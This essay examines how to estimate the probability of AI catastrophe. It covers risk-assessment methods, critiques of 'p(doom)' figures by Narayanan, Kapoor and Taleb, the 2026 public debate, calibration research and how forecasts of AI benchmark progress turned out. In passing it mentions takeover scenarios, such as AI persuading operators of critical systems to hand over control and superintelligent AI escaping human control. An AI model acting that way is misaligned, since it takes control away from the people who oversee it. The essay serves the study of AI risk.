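Nobody has calculated the chance of AI catastrophe in a way comparable to the *Reactor Safety Study*. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) try to adapt methods from the nuclear and aerospace industries, and describe why this is hard. Engineers can divide a power grid into parts with known failure rates, but nobody can yet do this with a large AI model. Unlike a valve, an AI system might also find a route to its objective that its designers never considered. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that a whole safety assessment may become invalid if its assumptions about the system's behaviour are wrong. They recommend estimating likelihoods in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of as exact probabilities.

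A figure such as 0.1% for an AI catastrophe therefore cannot be more trustworthy than the argument behind it. Suppose someone gives 0.1% because they expect people to notice a dangerous system and switch it off in time. If the chance of catastrophe would be 5% without that safeguard, they must be at least 98% sure it will work, even if it removes the risk completely when it does. Someone who is 90% sure should give at least 0.5%. In Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein's experiment, people who felt 99% sure were right about 73% of the time. Anyone who gives a very small probability should be able to say which conditions it depends on and how likely each one is.

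The formula corrects the result of a single argument, however, and some estimates already allow for errors in the arguments behind them. A superforecaster who says 0.4% for human extinction caused by AI, the median in the 2022 tournament, may have reasoned that the main scenarios come to 0.1% and then raised the figure to allow for mistakes. Applying the formula to that figure would count the same doubt twice. Readers can tell whether an estimate includes such an allowance only if the forecaster explains how they reached it.

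The same correction lowers very high estimates. Suppose an argument implies a 90% chance of catastrophe. A reader who thinks the argument has an even chance of being sound, and who would put the risk at 2% if it is not, should estimate 46% overall. Doubt about arguments weakens the case for 90% as well as the case for 0.1%, but it gives no reason to prefer 2% to 10%.

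## The case against putting numbers on unprecedented risks

Some critics think that probabilities for unprecedented risks have so little evidence behind them that there is no point debating whether they are too high or too low. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this case about human extinction caused by AI. Several journalists took up their argument in autumn 2026, after a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic publicly put that risk above 10%. Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about extreme events, argues separately that even an accurate probability leaves out how much harm the event would do.

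### What a government has to justify

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a government must justify limits on people's freedom, and that in a liberal democracy it shouldn't act on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A gambler, by contrast, can accept or ignore a tipster's odds on the Kentucky Derby without hearing any reasons. One of their examples is a restriction on the open release of AI models, which would disadvantage the people and companies who benefit from them. If officials justify the restriction by citing a 10% chance of extinction, they need to be able to explain where the 10% came from.

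Narayanan and Kapoor object to using these estimates of AI extinction risk in public policy. A forecaster could justify an estimate by pointing to similar past cases, calculating from a reliable theory, or showing a good record of judgement, and they argue that none of these works for AI extinction. They don't mind researchers or companies forecasting AI risk, and they don't share the older doubt, which Mellers and colleagues find in Mill and Keynes, that a unique event can have a probability at all.

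### Choosing comparable cases

An insurer estimates a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, known as a reference class. The insurer could group drivers by city, age or type of car, and no single grouping is correct. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the choice might change the estimate by 20%, which is small enough for the estimate to be useful in insurance.

The choice of comparison matters more in politics. Narayanan and Kapoor quote Tetlock's example of a Greek exit from the euro. No country had left by 2015, but a forecaster could still compare it with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. For AI extinction, people have proposed comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps with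 the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

Other rare events have the same problem to a lesser degree. Goodwin and Wright, in *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events*, point out that the more specific an event is, the fewer past cases resemble it. It is easier to predict the number of terrorist attacks in the world this year than the number of terrorist kidnappings this week. Even a large set of past cases can mislead, because it may contain no extreme ones and the conditions that produced it may have changed.

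Forecasters can answer that a broad reference class is better than none. Space Shuttle managers, for example, would have made a much better estimate if they had used the failure rate of earlier rockets. But for AI, the broad classes leave an enormous range of estimates. The extinction rate of mammals gives humanity about a 1 in 13,000 chance of extinction by 2100. If a forecaster instead collected ten past technologies that some experts thought could end humanity, none of which did, those cases would rule out only rates above about 26%. A forecaster can start from either class, and the choice will affect the answer far more than any later adjustment.

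### Calculating from a theory

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid cause a global famine, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to estimate how often large ones occur. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. This works because asteroid impacts obey the same physics at every size.

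Narayanan and Kapoor find no model from which the risk from AI could be calculated. Some researchers estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it would need as much as the human brain, but the brain's own requirements are uncertain. Even a correct estimate would not show whether people could control such an AI.

### Trusting the forecaster

Without past cases or a theory, an estimate rests on personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor regard the XPT as the best exercise of its kind. Yet after its participants had spent months trying to persuade one another, a quarter of its AI experts put the risk of extinction at 12% or more and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Participants' written reasons included speculation, such as AI persuading the operators of critical systems to hand over control, but few quantitative models.

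Narayanan and Kapoor think a good forecasting record is no evidence of skill at predicting AI extinction, because extinction is so unlike anything on which forecasters have a record. They ask readers to imagine someone who predicts elections very well and then announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Few people would believe the announcement, because skill at predicting elections is no evidence of skill at predicting alien landings.

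Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a track record cannot reveal whether a forecaster systematically overestimates very rare events. In their thought experiment, forecaster F knows the true chance of every event. Forecaster G knows it too but never forecasts below 1%, so G gives a one-in-a-million event a 1% chance. If the true chances are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, showing with 95% confidence that F is better would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the log score and a trillion under the Brier score.

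That is too strong, because their figures assume that F and G answer different questions, so the luck of which events each one gets outweighs the difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, most of that luck cancels out, and about 100,000 questions are enough to tell them apart under either score. If every question concerns an event with a true chance below 1%, about 1,000 are enough. A patient researcher could therefore detect G's error on ordinary rare events. But 1,000 independent questions of this kind are far more than any tournament has asked, and the result would not show that F's skill extends to forecasting extinction.

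Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and a high estimate can signal commitment among people who work on AI safety. Forecasting also attracts people who already worry about catastrophes. These effects are plausible, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't measure them. They also set aside reasons why the estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof is on people who want restrictions. That may be a fair rule for a policy debate, but it isn't evidence of whether the estimates are too high or too low.

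They add that the log score's heavy penalty for near-certain errors encourages high answers. But as they acknowledge in a note, the best answer for an uncertain forecaster is the average of the range, not its top. Suppose someone thinks the chance lies between 0.01% and 1%, with every order of magnitude equally likely. The median is 0.1% and the average is 0.21%, so the best answer under the log score is roughly double the median.

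### Policy without the estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that make sense across the whole range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they say would probably increase the risk. One commenter on their essay asked how they could know this if the risk is so hard to estimate, and whether policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high. This is a good objection because predicting that restrictions will backfire also requires evidence, and doubts about extinction estimates don't provide it.

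They distrust these estimates but still think AI is important. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compared AI to electricity and the internet and rejected the picture of it as a separate, superintelligent species. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative but expect the pace of change to be limited more by how slowly people and organisations adapt than by AI's capabilities. They favour a broad set of defences centred on resilience, with alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as intended, as only one part. They also want evidence on whether AI can improve itself, how fast it spreads and what slows it down. Researchers can observe much of this, and the 2024 essay likewise supported forecasts of AI milestones.

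### Equal probabilities, unequal harm

Taleb's objection would apply even if forecasters were perfectly calibrated. Suppose two dangers each have a 1% chance of killing at least 10 million people this decade. The first would kill 10 million. The second would kill 10 million nine times out of ten and a billion the other time. A forecaster asked for the probability of at least 10 million deaths from each danger should answer 1% both times, but the expected number of deaths is 100,000 for the first and 1.09 million for the second.

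Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, compares such questions to health insurance that pays the same lump sum to anyone who is "very ill", whatever the illness. Write *P*ₓ for the probability that the harm exceeds *x*. The expected harm from events above a threshold *K* is then

*K* *P*ₖ + the sum of *P*ₓ over all *x* above *K*,

where the sum is an integral. People who multiply a disaster's probability by its minimum size calculate only the first term. In the example, this gives 100,000 deaths for both dangers, and the second term adds another 990,000 for the second danger.

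The second term is large for fat-tailed harms, where a few extreme events account for much of the total. In a common model, *P*ₓ is proportional to *x* to the power −*α*, and the average event above a threshold is *α*/(*α* − 1) times the threshold, which is 1.5 times when *α* is 3 and 7.7 times when *α* is 1.15. When *α* is 1 or below, the average is infinite. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020) reports that *α* is below 1 for pandemics. A real pandemic can't kill more people than exist, so the true average is finite, but it depends heavily on the worst cases.

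Taleb also uses the argument against the finding that people overestimate rare dangers. People asked about tornadoes may consider how much harm one could do, and psychologists may mistake this sensible concern for an error about probability. This could explain some survey answers, but it is less convincing for the causes-of-death study, which asked how many people died each year and so already included the size of the harm.

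The objection is much weaker for human extinction, because the number of deaths is fixed. An AI catastrophe could kill anything from 10% of humanity to everyone, so death tolls could differ by at most a factor of ten, leaving aside future generations. Asking for the probabilities of both catastrophe and extinction helps. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the XPT's figures for all causes by 2100. Experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 20% and of extinction at 6%, which implies that about 30% of catastrophes would end in extinction. Superforecasters put the chances at 9% and 1%, which implies about 11%. For smaller AI disasters, which might kill a thousand people or a hundred million, a single probability is very little guide to the expected harm.

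### The exchange with Tetlock

In 2020, Taleb and colleagues dismissed the use of tournaments to assess extreme risks as the "superforecasting" masquerade. Tetlock and colleagues replied in 2022 that their programme never had that aim. They compared the criticism to rejecting a treatment that improves eyesight by 30% because patients still can't see predators miles away. They also said that forecasters try to tell real threats from false ones, while policymakers decide how many false alarms to accept.

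In their own illustration, forecasting skill does little to help the most cautious policymakers. To catch 99% of real threats, an official relying on superforecasters would also have to raise the alarm in 90% of harmless cases, compared with 96% for one relying on ordinary forecasters. These figures come from a rough hypothetical curve for mid-range events, so the gap could be even smaller for rare ones.

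When survival is at stake, Taleb and colleagues want "evidence of no harm" before anyone runs the risk. They limit this rule to systemic risks that multiply, as infections do, and accept that some warnings are frivolous. But someone has to judge which warnings are frivolous, partly by how improbable they are. Tetlock and colleagues' stronger argument is that, without this judgment, anyone with a frightening story could veto any technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider.

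Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, answered that skill at estimating the probability of crossing a threshold gives no information about the expected harm beyond it. They added that a word such as "war" does not define an event, because a war can have 200 casualties or a million. A precise threshold doesn't solve the problem, because a small error in probability can correspond to a huge error in size. If *α* is 0.5, for example, an event with a tenth of the probability is 100 times as large. They also challenged Tetlock and colleagues to prove that refining the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would matter in any practical situation.

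Such a change would seldom matter, because it would affect only someone whose threshold for acting lies between the two figures, such as a shipping company considering a precaution that costs 16% of the loss it would prevent. A change from 1% to 10% would matter to many more people. The claim that the probability provides no information about expected harm also goes too far. Expected harm is the probability multiplied by the average size of the event, so if the probability doubles and the average size stays the same, expected harm doubles too. Taleb and colleagues are right that somebody must also estimate the size, but they don't explain in their reply how to identify a frivolous warning without judging how probable the event is.

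Taleb's argument also leads to a different policy from Narayanan and Kapoor's. Taleb and colleagues wrote in 2020 that passengers who doubt the pilot's skill should get off the plane, and that more uncertainty strengthens the case for precaution. Narayanan and Kapoor think uncertainty weakens the case for restricting AI. Both sides distrust the numbers, but Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, while Taleb and colleagues put it on those who create a risk to everyone's survival.

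### The argument over "p(doom)" in autumn 2026

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post accusing AI companies of gambling with people's lives. The post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, backed Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. The article explains that a 10% "p(doom)", insiders' shorthand for the probability of an AI catastrophe, can express enormous uncertainty inside a laboratory, while outsiders hear it as they would hear an aircraft maker's safety chief announce a one in ten chance of disaster. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people use the term to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society.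 It also quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, whose own estimate is 10–20%, saying that anyone who gives such estimates is "really just making a wild guess".

*Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign", and *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science* (Wright, 2026) makes the same complaint in its headline. *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (Gold, 2026) adds that people treat a percentage from someone with Hubinger's job title as expertise, although no field has a record of predicting extinction by AI. Details also get lost as such numbers spread. Shendruk gives the deadline for Hubinger's estimate as 2030, but the post said a decade.

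Shendruk's claim that experts' guesses are no better than anyone else's goes beyond the evidence. Shendruk quotes a survey's acknowledgment that AI researchers are not accurate forecasters in general, but that doesn't show that everyone is equally bad. Shendruk's observation that religions have wrongly predicted the end of the world for thousands of years is also weak evidence about the risk, because a correct prediction would have left nobody to record it.

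Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, credits Tetlock with making forecasters define their events and set deadlines, but points out that we can't check a forecast of extinction by waiting for the deadline. Harford also doubts that an accurate number would be enough. A leading maker of mainframe computers once forecast the world's demand for computing power but gave little thought to whether laptops and game consoles would supply it. The forecast might have been exactly right and still left the company unprepared.

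Harford sees more promise in a new project, with Tetlock among its members, that also forecasts smaller AI disasters, starting with losses of a billion pounds or a thousand lives. People can observe how often losses of that size occur, which might help them estimate the frequency of larger ones. Astronomers use this method for asteroids, but it depends on small and large events having the same cause. That may be true of AI-assisted cyberattacks. It is much less clear that people can use accidents with today's systems to estimate how often a superintelligent one would escape human control.

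### What stated numbers reveal

Karger defends using numbers because people already do so implicitly. Participants in congressional hearings on AI assume that the risk is large enough to matter, but they rarely state the probability they have in mind. When they do, others can see how much the estimates differ and track changes over time, as economists have done for decades with surveys of expected inflation.

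Karger describes a later study of 22 people, some of whom put the chance of an AI disaster by 2100 at about 25% and others at 0.1%. When the researchers asked about a broader set of bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years, the two groups gave 40% and 30% respectively. Much of their dispute was therefore about timing, which the labels "worried" and "sceptical" would not have shown. But the study also supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because the participants spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject and hardly moved towards each other. The best short-term question the researchers found would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap by 2030.

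Hickman (2024), a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends probabilities against Narayanan and Kapoor in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. Hickman argues that probabilities let people see who is consistently right about AI progress and that they can complement scenario planning, in which an organisation prepares for several imagined futures. Narayanan and Kapoor already accept forecasts of AI progress, so the dispute is over whether skill at those forecasts carries over to forecasting catastrophe. Goodwin and Wright see value in scenario planning but warn that its users can also fixate on present conditions and mistaken ideas of cause and effect.

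Numbers can also hide disagreement. Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described a p(doom) of 15% as techno-optimistic, while Narayanan and Kapoor would use that label only for a figure about a thousand times lower. Karger concedes that nobody knows how to elicit very small probabilities well, and that there is less evidence that online volunteers' forecasts are useful than that weather forecasts are.

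### Deciding without an agreed number

The mathematician Timothy Gowers says he doesn't know how worried to be, but he calculates in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that if mathematicians could cut the chance of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. This calculation needs an estimate of what the mathematicians' work would achieve, which may be even harder to get than an estimate of the risk. Another commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay explains why. Astronomers can estimate how likely an asteroid strike would be if nobody tried to prevent it, but AI has no such baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable in the ordinary course of making them useful. A low estimate of AI risk may therefore mean that the forecaster expects precautions to work, so it would be a poor reason to drop them.

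If the effect of a policy were known, people could make some decisions without agreeing on a probability. Suppose a measure would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe by a tenth, and a catastrophe would kill 800 million people. If the measure costs as much as society would pay to prevent 100,000 deaths, it is worth adopting when the risk exceeds 0.125%. The XPT superforecasters' 2% and the AI experts' 12% both exceed that threshold, so both groups could support the measure. If it costs as much as society would pay to prevent four million deaths, the risk has to exceed 5%, and the two groups would disagree. Narayanan and Kapoor advise looking for policies that suit a range of estimates, which would support the cheaper measure but not settle whether to adopt the more expensive one.

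Tetlock and colleagues' argument implies that a government that rejects the more expensive measure is acting as if the risk were below 5%, even if nobody states a figure. But a decision doesn't always reveal a belief about probability. A court may acquit someone it thinks is probably guilty, because it requires more than probable guilt before it punishes anyone. Courts set this high standard because they consider convicting an innocent person worse than freeing a guilty one. Narayanan and Kapoor ask for a similar standard before the state restricts AI. To defend it, a government would have to judge how bad an unnecessary restriction would be compared with a catastrophe it could have prevented.

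## How the same forecasts can be both too high and too low

The two studies of causes of death seem to conflict, since people overestimated rare causes in one and greatly underestimated their chance of being wrong in the other. One reason is that the researchers sorted the answers differently. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues started with the true death tolls and looked at people's estimates for each cause, while Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein started with the odds people gave and counted how often they were right.

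### Random error

Erev et al. (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, showed that the way researchers sort probability judgements can produce this conflict by itself. Researchers who sort by the true probability usually find underconfidence. In an experiment by the psychologist Ward Edwards, for example, one bag holds 700 red poker chips and 300 blue ones, and another holds 300 red and 700 blue. Someone draws 12 chips from one of the bags, replacing each before drawing the next, and gets eight red and four blue. The chance that this is the mostly red bag is 97%, but people typically say 70% or 80%. Researchers who sort by the stated probability usually find overconfidence. Erev et al. analysed three existing studies both ways and got both results from the same data. They then reproduced the pattern with a model in which people have a true judgement but add a random error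 when they state it.

Suppose that 900 events have a true chance of 1% and 100 have a true chance of 10%. A forecaster knows that these are the only two probabilities but mistakenly puts a fifth of each group in the other.

| | True chance 1% | True chance 10% | Expected to happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster says 1% | 720 events | 20 events | 9.2 of 740, or 1.24% |
| Forecaster says 10% | 180 events | 80 events | 9.8 of 260, or 3.8% |

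The events that the forecaster puts at 1% happen 1.24% of the time, so those forecasts are slightly too low. But the events whose true chance is 1% get an average forecast of 2.8%, because the forecaster puts a fifth of them at 10%. A critic could correctly use the first figure to show that the forecaster understates small risks, or the second to show that the forecaster overstates them. The forecasts of 10% are much too high, because true 1% events are so common that those wrongly put at 10% outnumber the true 10% events in that group.

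A reader who has only the forecast needs to know how often events given that forecast happen. The average forecast for events with a known chance is useful for other purposes, such as finding out whether the public exaggerates a risk that scientists have already measured.

Random error can also raise small probabilities on average without any mix of larger ones. Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, model a person who estimates how common an event is by recalling past episodes and counting those that include it. The person misreads each episode with a small probability *d*. If the event's true share of episodes is *P*, the average estimate is

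*P*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *P*)*d* = *P* + *d* − 2*dP*.

If *d*, the chance of misreading a remembered episode, is 5%, the average estimate is 50% for an event with a true share of 50%, 5.9% for one with a true share of 1%, and 5.1% for one with a true share of 0.1%. Estimates for rare events are too high because nearly all the remembered episodes are ones without the event, and each of these that is misread gets counted as an occurrence. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan's formula for traders' beliefs on Kalshi describes the same straight line, with their *β* equal to 2*d*. Misreading 4.5% of remembered cases would therefore produce all the misjudgement that their model needs to explain the longshot bias.

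Costello and Watts tested their theory by adding people's probability estimates for two events and subtracting their estimates for "both" and "at least one". Probability theory requires the result to be zero, and in their model the errors cancel too. In two experiments the average was very close to zero, even though the separate estimates were biased. That is good evidence for random error, because we wouldn't expect biases from crude rules of thumb to cancel. It is less clear that the model applies to events that have never happened, since nobody can recall instances of them.

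### How many of the events happen

The size and direction of the error also depend on which events are on the list. Both could change if the list had different proportions of 1% and 10% events, even if the forecaster in the example kept making the same mistakes.

| True 1% events | True 10% events | How often events given 1% happen | How often events given 10% happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 100 | 1.2% | 3.8% |
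| 500 | 500 | 2.8% | 8.2% |
| 100 | 900 | 7.2% | 9.8% |

Events with a true probability of 1% get an average forecast of 2.8% on all three lists. A forecast of 1% is nearly right on the first list, but on the last list, events with that forecast happen seven times as often as predicted. Because of random error, events with a given forecast happen at a rate closer to the average for their whole list, and that average rises from 1.9% on the first list to 9.1% on the last.

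Random error helps reconcile the market data with the quiz data, since both sort events by the probability people stated. In Kalshi markets that mostly end in "no", cheap contracts win less often than their prices imply. In Friedman's survey of national security officials, which contained many true statements, those the officials thought unlikely were true far more often than they expected. Random error would push the results in these directions even if traders and officials were equally good judges, but it may not account for the whole gap.

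The choice of questions can therefore change how a forecaster's record looks. IARPA rejected questions about events that seemed to have less than a 10% chance of happening. Researchers who test AI forecasters sometimes write questions from news reports after the events, and Paleka and colleagues point out that news reports are more likely to cover things that happened. One such question asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. A forecaster would be right to give that almost no chance, but the question probably exists only because it happened. Researchers often add altered versions of these questions that resolve the other way. Even so, Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the questions in one such data set are too specific for anyone to have asked in advance.

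### Hard and easy questions

Quiz takers are usually overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard–easy effect. When a question has two possible answers, such as whether Finland or Zambia has more people, the switch from overconfidence to underconfidence comes at about 75% accuracy. Many psychologists took the effect as evidence of a flaw in how people think.

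Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, argue that much of the effect is statistical. On a two-answer question, confidence runs from 50% to 100%, so any error in stating it can only be upward for people who know nothing and should say 50%, and only downward for people who are always right and should say 100%. Juslin and colleagues estimate that people's stated confidence varies randomly by about 14 percentage points. This alone would make people look six points overconfident when they are right half the time, and six points underconfident when they are always right. Lucky guesses add to the effect, because they raise a group's accuracy and lower its measured overconfidence by the same amount.

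The choice of questions matters even more. Juslin and colleagues reviewed 95 sets of questions that researchers had picked by hand or without describing their method, and 35 sets that researchers had drawn at random from a defined list, such as all the countries in the world. Average confidence was 73% for both kinds. Accuracy was 64% on the hand-picked sets and 72% on the random ones, so overconfidence fell from nine points to one when the questions were random. Quiz writers seem to like surprising facts, and sensible reasoning gives the wrong answer to questions about them.

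Critics objected that the random sets were easier. Juslin and colleagues therefore compared sets on which people were right 65% of the time, and found ten points of overconfidence on the hand-picked sets and five on the random ones. So difficulty explains only some of the gap. In their own laboratory's data, overconfidence rose 6 points for each 10-point fall in accuracy. After they corrected for lucky guesses and the limits of the scale, the rise was only 2 points and was no longer statistically significant.

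Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, goes further and concludes from a mathematical derivation that all types of judges show the effect in nearly all realistic situations. Finding it in forecasters therefore reveals little about how they think. Harvey (1997) had already disputed part of this argument. Some overconfidence remains when researchers choose questions fairly, and Harvey thinks that people who blame random error are using "overconfidence" to mean something different from what psychologists set out to explain. The dispute matters for anyone trying to improve forecasters' thinking, but a government that relies on a 1% forecast that is too low faces the same danger whether bias or random error caused the mistake.

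A hard question about world events is one where the usual clues are misleading. A forecaster who has learned to expect little political change, which is usually right, would give probabilities that are far too low for a list of revolutions that happened.

### Giving a range or judging an event

People who give ranges for unknown quantities are often extremely overconfident, but they do much better when someone else supplies the range. Hansson, Juslin and Winman (2003), in *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*, asked 20 students for ranges they were 50%, 75% or 100% sure contained the populations of various countries. Another 20 students saw the same ranges and gave the probability that each contained the right figure. The second group was much less overconfident. In *Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004), the same researchers repeated the comparison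 in two experiments, and judging ranges almost eliminated the overconfidence.

Hansson and colleagues think that people answer by recalling a few similar cases and treating them as typical. A student asked about Burma's population may recall the populations of four other Asian countries. To give a range that is 50% likely to be right, the student takes the middle of those four figures. But four cases usually vary less than the full set, and their centre may differ from the full set's. In a simulation, such ranges contained the true value only 34% of the time. To judge someone else's range, the student only counts how many of the four cases fall inside it, and that share is about right on average.

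If people base their ranges on the few cases they can recall, that would explain why the true value fell outside the ranges of Alpert and Raiffa's students about 40% of the time, whether it was supposed to do so 2% or 0.2% of the time. Someone who can recall only three cases can't give a range wider than the distance between the smallest and the largest. When Hansson and colleagues simulated this, about half of the true values fell outside ranges that should have contained all of them.

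The gap between the formats may partly reflect how researchers score them. In *Coherence and Consistency of Investors' Probability Judgments*, participants gave ranges for future share prices and estimated the chance that each price would reach a certain level. When the researchers converted each range into an implied probability of reaching that level and scored both kinds of answer the same way, they found no difference in calibration. The participants also had the same information about each share in front of them, so they may have relied less on a few remembered cases.

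### Dividing an event into parts

People usually give an event a higher probability when it is described as a list of its parts. In *Support Theory* (1994), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler found that people give a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" than to death from "natural causes", although the two mean the same thing. Describing the alternatives in detail lowers the probability. People might take the list as a hint from the researchers, so Tversky and Koehler also ran a test in which the researchers did not choose the number. They asked each person to take the last digit of their own phone number and estimate what percentage of couples have that many children. The average estimates for the ten digits still added up to more than 100%.

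Random error would produce this effect too. In Costello and Watts's model, the estimates for *n* separate parts add up to (*n* − 1)*d* more than the estimate for the whole, on average. Suppose *d* is 5%, and someone's memories imply a 1% chance of a disaster that could happen in five equally likely ways. This person's estimate for the disaster as a whole will average 5.9%, but if asked about the five ways separately, they will give each about 5.2%, for a total of 26%.

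The model also predicts that the estimates for an event and its opposite will add up to 100%. Experiments generally support this, but random error can't explain why Friedman's officials leaned towards "yes" on both versions of a question.

People also tend towards giving each possibility they have in mind an equal probability. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen found this in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, so an analyst who lists the possibilities partly determines the answers. An earlier study by Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich asked some people for the chance that Sunday would be hotter than every other day next week, which suggests two possibilities, and others for the chance that the hottest day would be Sunday, which suggests seven. The first group gave higher answers. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated most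 of that study with 603 Americans. They found a weaker effect in most cases, and no consistent support for it when people chose between bets instead of stating probabilities.

The pull towards equal shares is strongest when people know little. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, a model of how people form probabilities, explains this by assuming that they start from equal shares and move away as they recall more evidence. *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field* (Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues, 2013) found signs of the pull even when money was at stake, in horse races and in prediction markets for economic statistics. In a race with ten horses, equal shares would be 10% each, so the pull raises the price of outsiders and lowers that of favourites, as the longshot bias does.

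These effects can move estimates of AI catastrophe in either direction. A survey that asks separately about an AI-designed disease, an AI-run war and a loss of control over AI will probably get a higher total than one that asks about AI catastrophe as a whole. A survey that first describes several ways people might prevent a catastrophe will probably get a lower estimate.

### What a correction would require

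No single correction works for small probabilities, because the direction of the error depends on the forecaster's random error, the mix of questions and the way they are asked. Applying the first list's correction to the last list in the example would change an almost correct forecast of 10% to 3.8%. The psychologist Jon Baron, quoted in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges*, also expects that no mathematical correction for people's ranges will work consistently, but thinks that changing how researchers ask for the ranges might help a lot.

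To correct an AI risk estimate, we would need to know how much random error it contains. Researchers could measure some of this error by asking the same people again months later, with different wording, and in odds as well as percentages. If someone says 10% in spring and 1% in autumn, with no news in between, both answers are much less precise than they look. But asking again wouldn't reveal an error that the person makes every time.

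To find a consistent error, researchers need outcomes. Satopää, Jensen and colleagues (2014), in *Probability Aggregation in Time-Series*, separated it from random error in forecasts by 2,365 people about 166 political events. In their model, the log-odds of a forecast equal

*b* × *X* + random error,

where *X* is the log-odds that the available information supports. A group is overconfident if its *b* is above 1 and underconfident if it is below 1. If *b* is 2, for example, a well-founded 10% becomes a forecast of about 1.2%. But forecasts of 1.2% would look exactly the same if *b* were 1 and the evidence really did support 1.2%. Satopää and colleagues could tell these cases apart only by checking the forecasts against what happened on many questions. No amount of agreement or disagreement among AI forecasters can replace that check.

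The mix of events is even harder to establish. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, and two readers agree that this forecaster makes the same mistakes as the one in the example. One reader thinks that nine in ten warnings of this kind concern 1% risks, and so should correct the estimate to 3.8%. The other thinks that nine in ten concern 10% risks, and so should correct it to 9.8%. The forecaster's past record can't settle their disagreement, because it is about how dangerous new technologies like AI usually are, which is much of what they wanted to learn from the forecast.

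## How forecasts of AI progress have turned out

Since about 2021, forecasters have given probabilities for AI systems' test scores, medals and mathematical proofs, and many of these forecasts can now be checked. We can use them to test for inversion, the possibility that events given small probabilities happen far more often than forecast on AI questions, but not on ordinary ones. If inversion is real, superforecasters' good record on elections and wars is a poor guide to the accuracy of their AI forecasts.

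### The first answers from the 2022 tournament

Participants in the XPT answered 172 questions in 2022. The 38 that had resolved by mid-2025 covered nuclear weapons, bioweapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. Three of the AI questions were about standard tests of language models: MATH (problems from school mathematics competitions), MMLU (a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts). A fourth was about when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, which happened in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group of participants had assigned to the results AI achieved.

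| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower AI progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on every question. The experts' 43.5% for QuALITY was hardly a miss. The Olympiad result, which the superforecasters put at 2.3%, is the only event in the table that happened after either group had given it a very low probability.

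Multiplying the four probabilities together would exaggerate how surprising the results were. If the results were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 32,000 under the superforecasters' forecasts and about 1 in 500 under the experts'. But larger models and better training raise scores on all these tests at once, so anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI would miss on all four. If that pace decided everything, the chance of all four results could be as high as the chance of the least likely one, which is 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The results favour the experts' forecasts by a factor of about 65 if we treat the tests as independent, but by a factor of less than four if we treat them as a single test.

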